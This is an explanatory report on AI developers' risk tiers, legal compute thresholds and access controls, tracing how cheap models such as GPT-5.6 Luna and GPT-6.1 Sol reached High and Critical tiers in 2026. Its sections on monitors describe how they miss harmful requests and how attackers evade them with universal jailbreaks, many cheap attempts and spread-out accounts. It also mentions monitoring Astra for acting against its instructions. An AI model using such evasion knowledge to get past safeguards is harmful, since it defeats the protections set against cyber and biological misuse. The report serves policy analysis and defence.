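# Capability thresholds when small, inexpensive AI models reach high-risk tiers

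## What capability tiers, compute thresholds and access controls are

AI developers sort their most capable models into tiers by the harm a model could help someone do. A model enters a high-risk tier when it reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its developer must add safeguards. The ability might be skill at breaking into well-defended computer systems, for instance. Lawmakers have tended instead to use a compute threshold, so their rules apply to a model if its training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Access controls limit who may use a model, or which of its abilities they may use.

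Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, published the first versions of their tier systems between September and December 2023. In 2026, cheap models began to reach tiers that flagships, each developer's most capable released models, had reached only months before. When the tier systems were first published, it was natural to expect that dangerous abilities would appear in the largest and most expensive models and be limited to them for some time.

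### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model consists of parameters, also called weights: billions of numbers that together determine how it continues a text. The text comes in tokens, short chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word. In training, a computer runs the model over trillions of tokens, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and nudges the parameters so that the predictions improve. Training compute is the count of single arithmetic steps (operations, or FLOP) in the whole process. For most language models a rule of thumb comes close enough:

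training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Of the six operations for each parameter and training token, two go into making the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four into working out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. Many recent designs use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and the formula then counts only those.

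Running a trained model requires only the two prediction operations, so the cost rises with the number of active parameters. Providers usually charge by the token. Here, a cheap model is one whose price per token is a small fraction of the flagship's, even if it is too large to run on a home computer. Price is a loose guide to size, since it also reflects hardware, competition and the provider's margin. It is a worse guide to training compute. For example, a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 75 trillion tokens takes the same 9 × 10^24 operations to train as the larger model above, but costs about a fifth as much to run.

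More training compute has usually meant more ability. Experiments since 2020 have found that as developers increase parameters and tokens together, a model's error in predicting unseen text falls along a smooth curve, and each further reduction takes a multiple of the compute the last one needed. Predicting text well requires facts, grammar and some ability to follow an argument or a computer program, so lower error has tended to improve performance on practical tasks, if unevenly. But the curve describes a single training method and kind of data. Better data and methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, which researchers call algorithmic progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's tiers, also credits advances in "reasoning", where a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, with producing new capabilities from less training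 than earlier methods needed.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. In each, OpenAI is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a model at Critical opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

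OpenAI classes a model as High if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so a new model can be High even if other chatbots already offer the same help.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. It might do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes such a model more concretely as one that can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A zero-day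 exploit is an attack on a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits, of every severity level, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

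A Critical model can beat stronger and more numerous defences than a High model can, and its methods are more novel. Automation alone does not separate the tiers, because a High model may also run an operation end to end.

If a model reaches High in either area, OpenAI must have security controls that meet the High standard, and it must have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model to outsiders. High in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, before large-scale use inside the company. If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, did not define that standard.

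OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in its coming flagship, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and let other work continue. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its new safeguards sufficient for release, which followed two days later. The Critical designation has so far meant some weeks of delay, tighter isolation and monitoring, and narrower access to the most dangerous abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework.

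A tier label is also less certain than its definition suggests. OpenAI runs automated tests, with pass marks fixed in advance, on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and can add deeper studies with outside experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Developers therefore often assign a tier as a precaution, and "treated as High" can mean merely that nobody could show the model was below the threshold. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High.

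### The equivalents at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons (Anthropic, 2026). This threshold is close to OpenAI's High. CB-2 is higher and concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic commits to automated filters, access controls and security controls at both thresholds, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

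Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels". Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the cyber level when it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model, Google must prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Despite the shared word, Google's "Critical" levels for weapons and cyber attacks are closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical.

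The companies differ on whether a tier's requirements can loosen once a dangerous ability becomes common. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than that developer. Google also counts the existence of similarly capable public models with few protections in favour of a release. According to GovAI, Anthropic's commitments on chemical and biological weapons apply regardless of what competitors do. At OpenAI and Google, the definition of a tier stays the same even if its requirements loosen.

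### Measuring an input or an ability

Two compute thresholds recur in law, the European Union's 10^25 operations and California's 10^26. The 100-billion-parameter model in the example above falls just under the European Union's threshold.

A compute threshold applies to an input, the amount of computation used to train a model. A developer can calculate this amount from its plans before training starts, and an inspector can later check it against records of chips and running time without testing the model. The figure is therefore easy to obtain and hard to dispute. But it is only a proxy for danger, so a threshold can cover a large model that poses little danger and miss a smaller one that is dangerous.

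A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, which is much closer to what people worry about than training compute is. It can be applied only once a model is at least partly trained, and it depends on tests that can miss things and on the judgement of people who mostly work for the developer. OpenAI's examples of releases that need testing include new frontier models, the publication of a model's weights, and distilled models (models trained on the outputs of a stronger one) that show unexpectedly large gains. Because training compute is not among the criteria, a small model can enter a high-risk tier at OpenAI while staying below every legal compute threshold, and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations can stay out of the tiers.

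### Kinds of access control

The first safeguard is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which some users try to get around with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some harmful requests still get through, developers add monitors to catch them. Anthropic (2026) describes a design from October 2024 with filters that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower checks afterwards, and a procedure for quickly blocking each new jailbreak. When a monitor flags a request, OpenAI may block the answer, pass the prompt to a less capable model or take action against the account.

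Vetted-user programmes relax some of these limits for people the provider has checked. They exist largely because attackers and defenders in cybersecurity use the same knowledge, so banning the subject would hurt the people who repair software. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists a similar trusted-access scheme, the Fairwind Program.

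A developer can also keep a model hosted, which means withholding the weights so that the model runs only on servers the developer or its partners control. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. Withholding the weights works only as long as nobody steals them, so the tier systems pair misuse safeguards with security controls.

Under export rules, governments can require a company to get a licence before it ships advanced chips to certain countries, and they could do the same for model weights.

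Monitors, account bans and vetted-user programmes work only while the model stays on its provider's servers, because the provider has to see who is using it and for what. A model keeps its trained refusals when its weights are released, but Google warns that release may allow others to remove safeguards added in training. Export rules on weights can restrict little once the weights are on the public internet. Export rules on chips do not depend on where a model is hosted. They limit who can train or run large models, so they matter less for a model that needs little hardware.

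### Three different lags

How long a dangerous ability stays confined to flagships depends on where it goes next, and people often run three delays together.

The lag from flagship to cheap hosted model is the time between a flagship model reaching a level of ability and a provider selling that same level at a small fraction of the price. The provider can still monitor use, refuse requests and vet customers, but more people can afford the ability, and an attacker can pay for many more attempts.

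The lag between a flagship model and an open-weight model with the same ability ends when anyone can download the open-weight model. After that, people can use it without going through a model provider, though running it may still require powerful hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to the commonly used four bits per parameter, needs about 500 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone. Most users would have to rent such hardware, and the rental companies could in principle notice what their customers do with it.

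The lag from flagship to personal computer ends when a model with the same ability can run on a home computer. A machine with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold roughly 50 billion parameters at the same compression. There is then no provider or rented server to monitor, and no restricted chip to withhold. The model's weights must be downloadable, so unless they leak, this lag cannot be shorter than the open-weight lag. Cheap hosted models and open-weight models can arrive in either order.

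Knowing the length of one of these lags is little help in estimating the others. Researchers call the period between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. It gives defenders time to patch software or screen orders for dangerous materials. A cheap hosted model with strong safeguards may shorten that period only slightly, while an open-weight model of equal ability could end it.

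Compute thresholds and access controls can also fail separately. A cheap model may have taken more than 10^26 operations to train and still be covered by the law, or it may fall below the legal thresholds but still be subject to all of its provider's monitoring. The question is whether, once cheap models reach high-risk tiers within months of flagship models, compute thresholds still identify the dangerous models and access controls still keep their capabilities from people who would misuse them.

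## How cheap models reached the high-risk tiers in 2026 and how they are guarded

OpenAI's releases show most clearly how this happened, because each major model comes with a system card, a report on tests and safeguards that states the model's tier. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed on 5 March. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes it as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that tier. GPT-5.5 Instant, then the everyday model in ChatGPT, joined the tier on 5 May.

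Cheap models reached OpenAI's High tier on 9 July, with the broad release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI rated all three models in the family High in both cybersecurity and biology: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a lower-cost option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), no smaller member of a model family had previously been rated High in any area. Four weeks later, OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT and made one of them the default for free users. The card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), lists both as High.

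Sol was the flagship in GPT-5.6, but from GPT-6 on, Astra is the flagship and Sol is a cheaper model below it. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*, found this change confusing. Luna remained the cheapest. Terra dropped out of the range in September and came back in October as GPT-6.1 Terra.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model, on 3 September at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, according to the tier decision quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card (Mowshowitz, 2026). GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's launch price.

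| Date in 2026 | Model | Place in OpenAI's range | Cybersecurity tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Specialised for programming | High |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Thinking | General-purpose reasoning model | High |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Everyday ChatGPT model | High |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Flagship, lower-cost and cheapest | High |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Flagship | Critical |
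| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Security model for approved customers | Critical |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Flagship and cheaper model | Critical |

GPT-6.2 Sol came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but a cheap model may have reached the Critical tier sooner. On 29 September, only 26 days after Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at the same $2 and $10. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises "near-Astra intelligence" in coding, computer use and professional work. Wheatley reported that it equalled Astra on DeepSWE 1.1, a software-engineering benchmark, and fell just short of it on AutomationBench, which tests multistep business tasks. Neither benchmark measures hacking, but if GPT-6.1 Sol was also Critical, GPT-6 Astra was alone in that tier for less than four weeks. The day before GPT-6.1 Sol went on sale, OpenAI declined to release the flagship of that generation, GPT-6.1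 Astra, on safety grounds.

GPT-6 Luna is far cheaper still, at $0.10 and $0.50, a hundredth of Astra's price. It came out with GPT-6 Sol in late September, when Pogorelec (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices*, reported that OpenAI had halved its developer prices. The July version of Luna was already in the High tier, so GPT-6 Luna would be too unless it were weaker than the model it replaced.

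OpenAI's smaller models have been following its larger ones into the high-risk tiers at shorter intervals. The company first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, and its smaller models took about a year to follow. The same step took about five months in cybersecurity, and the step to Critical took at most 75 days. Three intervals are weak evidence of a trend, and each depends partly on when OpenAI chose to release a model. The intervals also involve different kinds of cheap model. Those at High in July 2026 included the bottom of the range, while the one at Critical in November was just below the flagship. GPT-6.2 Sol also did not catch up in AI self-improvement, OpenAI's category for speeding up AI research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra reached High.

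Anthropic's mid-priced line had already reached a high-risk tier in 2025. That May, the company released Claude Opus 4, then its flagship, under AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the same safeguards 130 days later, in September, at a fifth of Opus 4's price. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the cheapest line, came out in October at the level below. OpenAI went further in 2026, when its cheapest model reached the high-risk tier in cybersecurity as well as biology.

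### How Luna qualified

The cybersecurity rating for the GPT-5.6 family rests largely on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a program or system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Older challenges had become too easy, so OpenAI picked 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with a lot of computing time. Sol solved 96.7% of them. Terra did better than GPT-5.5 but worse than Sol. Luna beat GPT-5.4 but not GPT-5.5, which was enough to pass OpenAI's threshold for High.

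The order was much the same on ExploitGym, a set of 869 known software flaws. The model receives a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into an attack that runs its own code on the target. Luna scored close to GPT-5.4, Terra scored close to GPT-5.5, and Sol scored higher than both. Luna reached in July roughly the level GPT-5.4 had reached in March. Because GPT-5.4 was rated High and the threshold had not changed, Luna had to be rated High as well.

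OpenAI ruled out Critical for all three models by testing only Sol. Sol spent several days at a time looking for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Many lines of investigation ran in parallel, and an automatic check tested every claimed success. Sol found promising memory errors and in some cases gained partial control over the program, but it never built a complete working attack. OpenAI reasoned that Terra and Luna could not be Critical either, because they had scored lower on easier tests.

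That inference is sensible if the models differ only in strength. It is weaker if a small model has a skill that the larger one lacks, or if its lower price lets someone run the small model far more often than the testers ran Sol. The security company Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio all tested Sol, but the card reports no outside capability results for Terra or Luna.

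### What "treated as High" establishes

In biology the evidence is less direct. OpenAI uses four tests for High, each with an indicative threshold based on how human experts did:

- On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, the threshold was 31%, and all the models passed. Sol scored highest, at 55.5%.
- On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the threshold was 54%, and all the models failed. Sol scored highest, at 43.5%.
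- On 60 questions about hands-on knowledge relevant to biological threats, the threshold was 80%. Terra scored 84.1%, counting its refusals as correct answers.
- On 156 questions about errors in unpublished protocols, the threshold was 36.4%, and Sol scored 48.0%.

OpenAI treated the models as High "precautionarily" because they passed three of four tests. It added that two of the tests may be saturated, meaning that recent models score so high that the results no longer distinguish them well, and that studies in real laboratories might change its assessment.

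One such study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), was a randomized trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. OpenAI had begun treating models as High in biology that same summer. That label is meant to indicate that a model helps novices get further, which the trial tested directly.

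The trial shows how large the gap can be between answering written questions about laboratory work and helping a beginner do the work. It doesn't prove that the label was wrong, because a trial of 153 people could easily miss a modest benefit, and the models of July 2026 were a year newer than those tested. Luna's High rating in biology is a precaution of the same kind, and a High rating doesn't demonstrate that a model has increased the number of people who can make a biological weapon.

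The cybersecurity label has firmer support because a capture-the-flag test makes the model do a version of the task instead of answering questions about it. These tests are still easier than real attacks. Sol completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, and the UK AI Security Institute concluded that it could attack small company networks with weak security if it already had access to the network and was told to attack. The Institute noted that real networks are larger and more complex than its simulation.

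### Monitors and account checks

The three GPT-5.6 models got mostly the same safeguards, starting with training to refuse harmful requests. On OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, run without any outside filter, Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time, Terra 95.0% and Luna 94.6%. The cheaper models, Terra and Luna, were no more likely than the flagship, Sol, to give a harmful answer on this test.

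A two-stage monitor backs up the refusals of all three models. A small, fast classifier scans each conversation for content related to biological or cyber threats. It passes anything it finds to a larger model, which reasons about the material, compares it with a list of threat types, and blocks answers that fall in a high-risk class. This saves money because the slower model examines only conversations on sensitive topics.

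OpenAI measured recall, the share of harmful examples that the whole system catches, on a deliberately difficult set. Recall was 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The system therefore missed nearly one in five of the harmful cybersecurity examples, which is substantial, although these figures don't apply to ordinary traffic.

OpenAI argues that a single miss matters little because a serious cyber attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange had an independent 19.4% chance of getting past the monitor, five in a row would get through about three times in 10,000. But the chances may not be independent, because someone with a "universal" jailbreak, which works on many different requests without being rewritten, may get past the monitor every time. OpenAI therefore focused its own testing on finding universal jailbreaks and spent more than 700,000 GPU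 hours on an automated search for them, but outside testers still got past the safeguards.

Sol and Terra each have an activation classifier, a protection that Luna lacks. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations, and certain patterns in them tend to come before harmful content. When the classifier detects one of these patterns, the system pauses the answer while a separate process checks the text, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. The patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train a new classifier for each.

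OpenAI says it fitted the safeguards to each model's abilities, which would justify giving the weakest model fewer of them. The published recall figures do not show whether Luna is as well covered as the others, because OpenAI gives one figure per subject for the whole monitoring system. Luna's own recall could be lower, since the first stage of that system also uses activations only on Sol and Terra.

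OpenAI also checks accounts for patterns across conversations. If an account keeps trying to chain exploits together or search for flaws on a large scale, OpenAI may review it automatically or by hand. It can then tighten the filters, cut off advanced abilities, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or close the account. When people reach a model through another company's product, that company can attach an identifier for each user so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. The identifier is optional, which matters more for a cheap model because low prices make it attractive to build large consumer services on it.

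By November, the GPT-6.2 models had proved less resistant to jailbreaks than expected, so OpenAI changed what both would refuse in high-risk areas. Mowshowitz credited the company with reporting the problem plainly but judged that the change had only partly fixed it. OpenAI also put what it called its strongest safeguards so far on GPT-6.2 Sol as well as Astra, and added protections against copying by distillation.

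### Programmes for vetted users

To join OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, part of its Daybreak programme, individuals verify their identity and organisations apply for their teams. Members can then use the ordinary models with looser filters for work such as analysing malware or confirming that a patch works. They must also turn on extra account security to keep access to the strongest models. A parallel programme for biology admits only organisations. In both programmes, monitoring stays on and the most dangerous categories of help stay blocked.

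The gap between public and vetted access widened with Critical models. At launch, most users could have GPT-6 Astra review code for flaws but not create exploits, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, went to a small group of approved customers on 5 November. According to OpenAI figures in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model built working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools. It also found 81 new high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, Firefox's maker, began releasing fixes soon after OpenAI reported them. The Firefox result is a good argument for vetted access because someone who wanted the flaws fixed found them first.

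Anthropic splits access by model name. In April 2026, its Project Glasswing programme gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking ability, so that they could secure their own software. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards on Fable passed some requests to a weaker model.

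Governments can also do the vetting. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview under an access process with the US government. OpenAI accepted this process as a short-term step but objected to making it the default, saying it kept the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders.

These programmes give defenders more time, but cheap models reduce it. Withholding an ability is useful only while public models lack it or have filters that effectively block its use. Once a model at a fifth of the price has the same underlying ability, the provider must maintain the same filters for a much larger group of users, and the programme's usefulness depends on how well those filters work.

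### Whether monitoring stays affordable

Some of the cost of guarding a model is fixed. OpenAI pays once per model or family to search for jailbreaks or train a classifier, and it can spread that cost over all the tokens it sells. But running the monitors costs money for every token they check, which could become harder to afford as token prices fall.

Suppose the reasoning monitor costs $1 per million tokens it reads, and the fast classifier sends it 2% of all traffic. Both figures are invented for illustration. The monitor then adds two cents per million tokens of traffic, a bearable 0.04% of GPT-6 Astra's output price, 0.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 4% of GPT-6 Luna's. If the monitor read all traffic instead, it would cost 2% of Astra's price, 10% of Sol's and twice Luna's.

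OpenAI already runs one monitor on that wider scale. It checks all of Astra's outside work that involves tools, such as running code or browsing, for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says this has a "significant compute cost". A company can absorb such a cost far more easily when it charges $50 per million output tokens than when it charges 50 cents.

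Monitors are language models too, so the improvements that make a model cheaper should also make its monitor cheaper. But spotting a disguised attack may take a stronger model than carrying out one of its steps, in which case the monitor would have to stay large while the model it monitors shrank. Human review doesn't get cheaper in the same way, and the few dollars a month that a customer spends on Luna won't pay for an hour of an investigator's time.

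OpenAI's August models, including the one it gives to free users, had the same safeguards as its July models. This suggests that the company sets its safety budget for the service as a whole and does not expect the revenue from each token to cover the cost of monitoring it. A provider with thinner margins, or one competing mainly on price, might not pay for the same safeguards.

### Many cheap attempts against one strong one

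A low price also changes what an attacker can try. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker using a model at a hundredth of the price can make 100 attempts for the cost of one, if each attempt uses the same number of tokens. A cheap model that succeeds 2% of the time would then have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, that chance falls to about 10%, and if it lacks a necessary skill altogether, more attempts will not help.

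In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which OpenAI summarises, GPT-5.5 completed an attack on a simulated corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Sol completed it in 7 of 10. If GPT-5.5's true success rate is 20%, five or six attempts would give it about the same chance of success as a single attempt by Sol, though both rates are rough because each model had only ten runs. Sol failed all ten attempts on a second simulated network with better defences. In OpenAI's multi-day search for flaws in hardened software, Sol had plenty of attempts but was limited by its judgement about which leads deserved effort and how to turn a crash into something useful, so more searching would not obviously have helped.

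The consequences of failure also matter. An attacker looking for flaws in a downloaded program can fail a thousand times unnoticed and check each candidate attack on their own machine, but one breaking into a live network may get only a few tries before the defenders respond. Cheap models should therefore help more with finding and preparing attacks than with carrying them out.

On a hosted model, every extra attempt gives the monitor another chance to catch the user, and the account checks look for repeated attempts. In discussing CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can break into web applications, OpenAI notes that a model that succeeds consistently may evade detection systems that look for attempts at scale. A flagship model that needs one try can therefore be harder to notice than a cheap model that needs fifty. An attacker can respond by spreading the tries over many accounts, which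 is easier when accounts are free.

Poorly defended systems are the most exposed to this. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had gained a "broad but shallow" ability to find and exploit flaws in such systems, possibly at scale. It designed part of its safeguards against small groups with moderate skill and little money that attack many of these systems at once and exploit whichever ones they can break into. The price of an attempt matters more to these groups than how capable the best model is.

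## Whether to keep compute thresholds or replace them

Luna's test results put it in OpenAI's High tier, but they would not affect whether it crossed a compute threshold. President Biden set the first such threshold in October 2023, when his executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump later revoked the order, but by then lawmakers in Europe and California had taken up the idea.

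### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute thresholds as an initial way to choose which models regulators should study closely. Regulators can't study them all, and they think training compute is the best available basis for choosing, though they call it a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the risk it poses. The developer of a model above the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. Regulators could require some precautions as soon as a model crossed the threshold, provided they lifted any that testing showed to be unnecessary.

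Developers know how much compute a model will use before they train it, so they can notify a regulator in advance. The company that rents them the chips can confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold automatically exempts academics and startups. Heim and Koessler argue that the threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who uses the same methods with less compute gets a weaker model.

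The Institute for Law and AI lists much the same advantages in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, and adds that abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply until training passed about 2 × 10^22 operations, after which they improved quickly. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, but an exploit also either works or doesn't. Tests of earlier models are therefore least informative about a model trained with more compute than any before it. If that model is dangerous, developers and defenders can prepare before the same ability spreads to models that need less compute.

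Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from late 2024, describes how a compute threshold would work in practice. A regulator sets the threshold just above the compute used for existing models, which testers already know to be harmless, and requires tests of any model above it. If the next generation also proves harmless, the regulator raises the threshold. Testing every new model instead would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of predictably harmless models, and many startups could not afford them. Other suggested triggers, such as the number of users, are known only after release. The essay is about catching dangerous abilities when they first emerge, and a footnote excludes the question of what to do once smaller models have them.

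### The case against

The policy analyst Dean Ball made an early case against thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024). American law regulates banks partly by size, which works tolerably well because banks generally want to grow. But AI developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

Ball also thought that regulators would do badly whether they raised the threshold or left it alone. If they raised it to keep pace with the largest models, it would cover only a few big companies, which already test their models, while smaller developers reached the same abilities with less compute. If they left it at 10^26, falling compute prices would eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight. The events of 2026 seem to support the first prediction. The second has not come true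 yet, since even the leading developers still train many of their models with less than 10^26 operations.

The AI researcher Sara Hooker likewise questioned in 2024 whether compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she raised some relevant problems but overlooked that thresholds are meant to have only a limited function.

By 2025 critics were objecting more specifically that much of a model's ability no longer came from the kind of compute the laws were designed around. Epoch AI, a research group, made this argument in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. One example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and 50% on hard competition mathematics, while o1 scored 77% and 95%.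 Epoch's best guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing.

A model's compute total leaves out some of the compute that went into it, such as the compute used to train a larger model it was distilled from or a separate "reward model" that graded its answers. After training, a model can also do more if it has tools such as a web browser, or more time to work out each answer.

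Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that compute is easy to count. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and a law would have to specify whether the lost compute counts. It would also have to specify how to count compute for models that keep learning after release, and for a model that needs little compute to train only because a much larger one discovered its design.

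Better accounting may not help much. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of which came from a large model with 500 billion parameters.

- Training the small model takes 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^24 operations.
- Writing the 2 trillion tokens takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 operations.
- Training the large model on 40 trillion tokens took 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

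The first two figures add up to 3.8 × 10^24, well below the threshold of 10^25. A regulator could bring the small model over the threshold only by also counting the compute used to train the large model. But that would also put every other model that learned from the large one over the threshold, including models too weak to be dangerous.

### What the disagreement turns on

Both sides agree that compute is an imperfect proxy, so the choice depends largely on how imperfect it has become. When Heim and Koessler wrote, training after pretraining usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and they recommended leaving it out of the count. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10 to 20% of the total. Heim and Koessler estimated that such later improvements were worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. At 20 times, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations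 could match an unimproved one trained with 10^26.

Improvements in pretraining have continued to accompany advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Caputo (2025) pointed to growing evidence that the era of progress through pretraining was ending, which would undermine the rules built on it, but that conclusion now looks too strong. Pretraining still doesn't account for all of a model's capability. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

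Compute thresholds can still work as a filter if new dangers appear first in models above the threshold. Epoch AI expects new abilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. That supports having a threshold, but it doesn't establish that 10^26 FLOP is the right one.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that were ahead of every earlier model. The count includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A filter at 10^26 therefore looks too high, because it could miss some advances when they first appear, as well as the cheap models that follow.

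Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that "most" may not include the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, which could have used more. He guessed that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods make each operation three times as effective, matching it would still take 10^26. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, the most alarming case of 2026, may therefore have appeared above the threshold, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell without the company's figure for that model.

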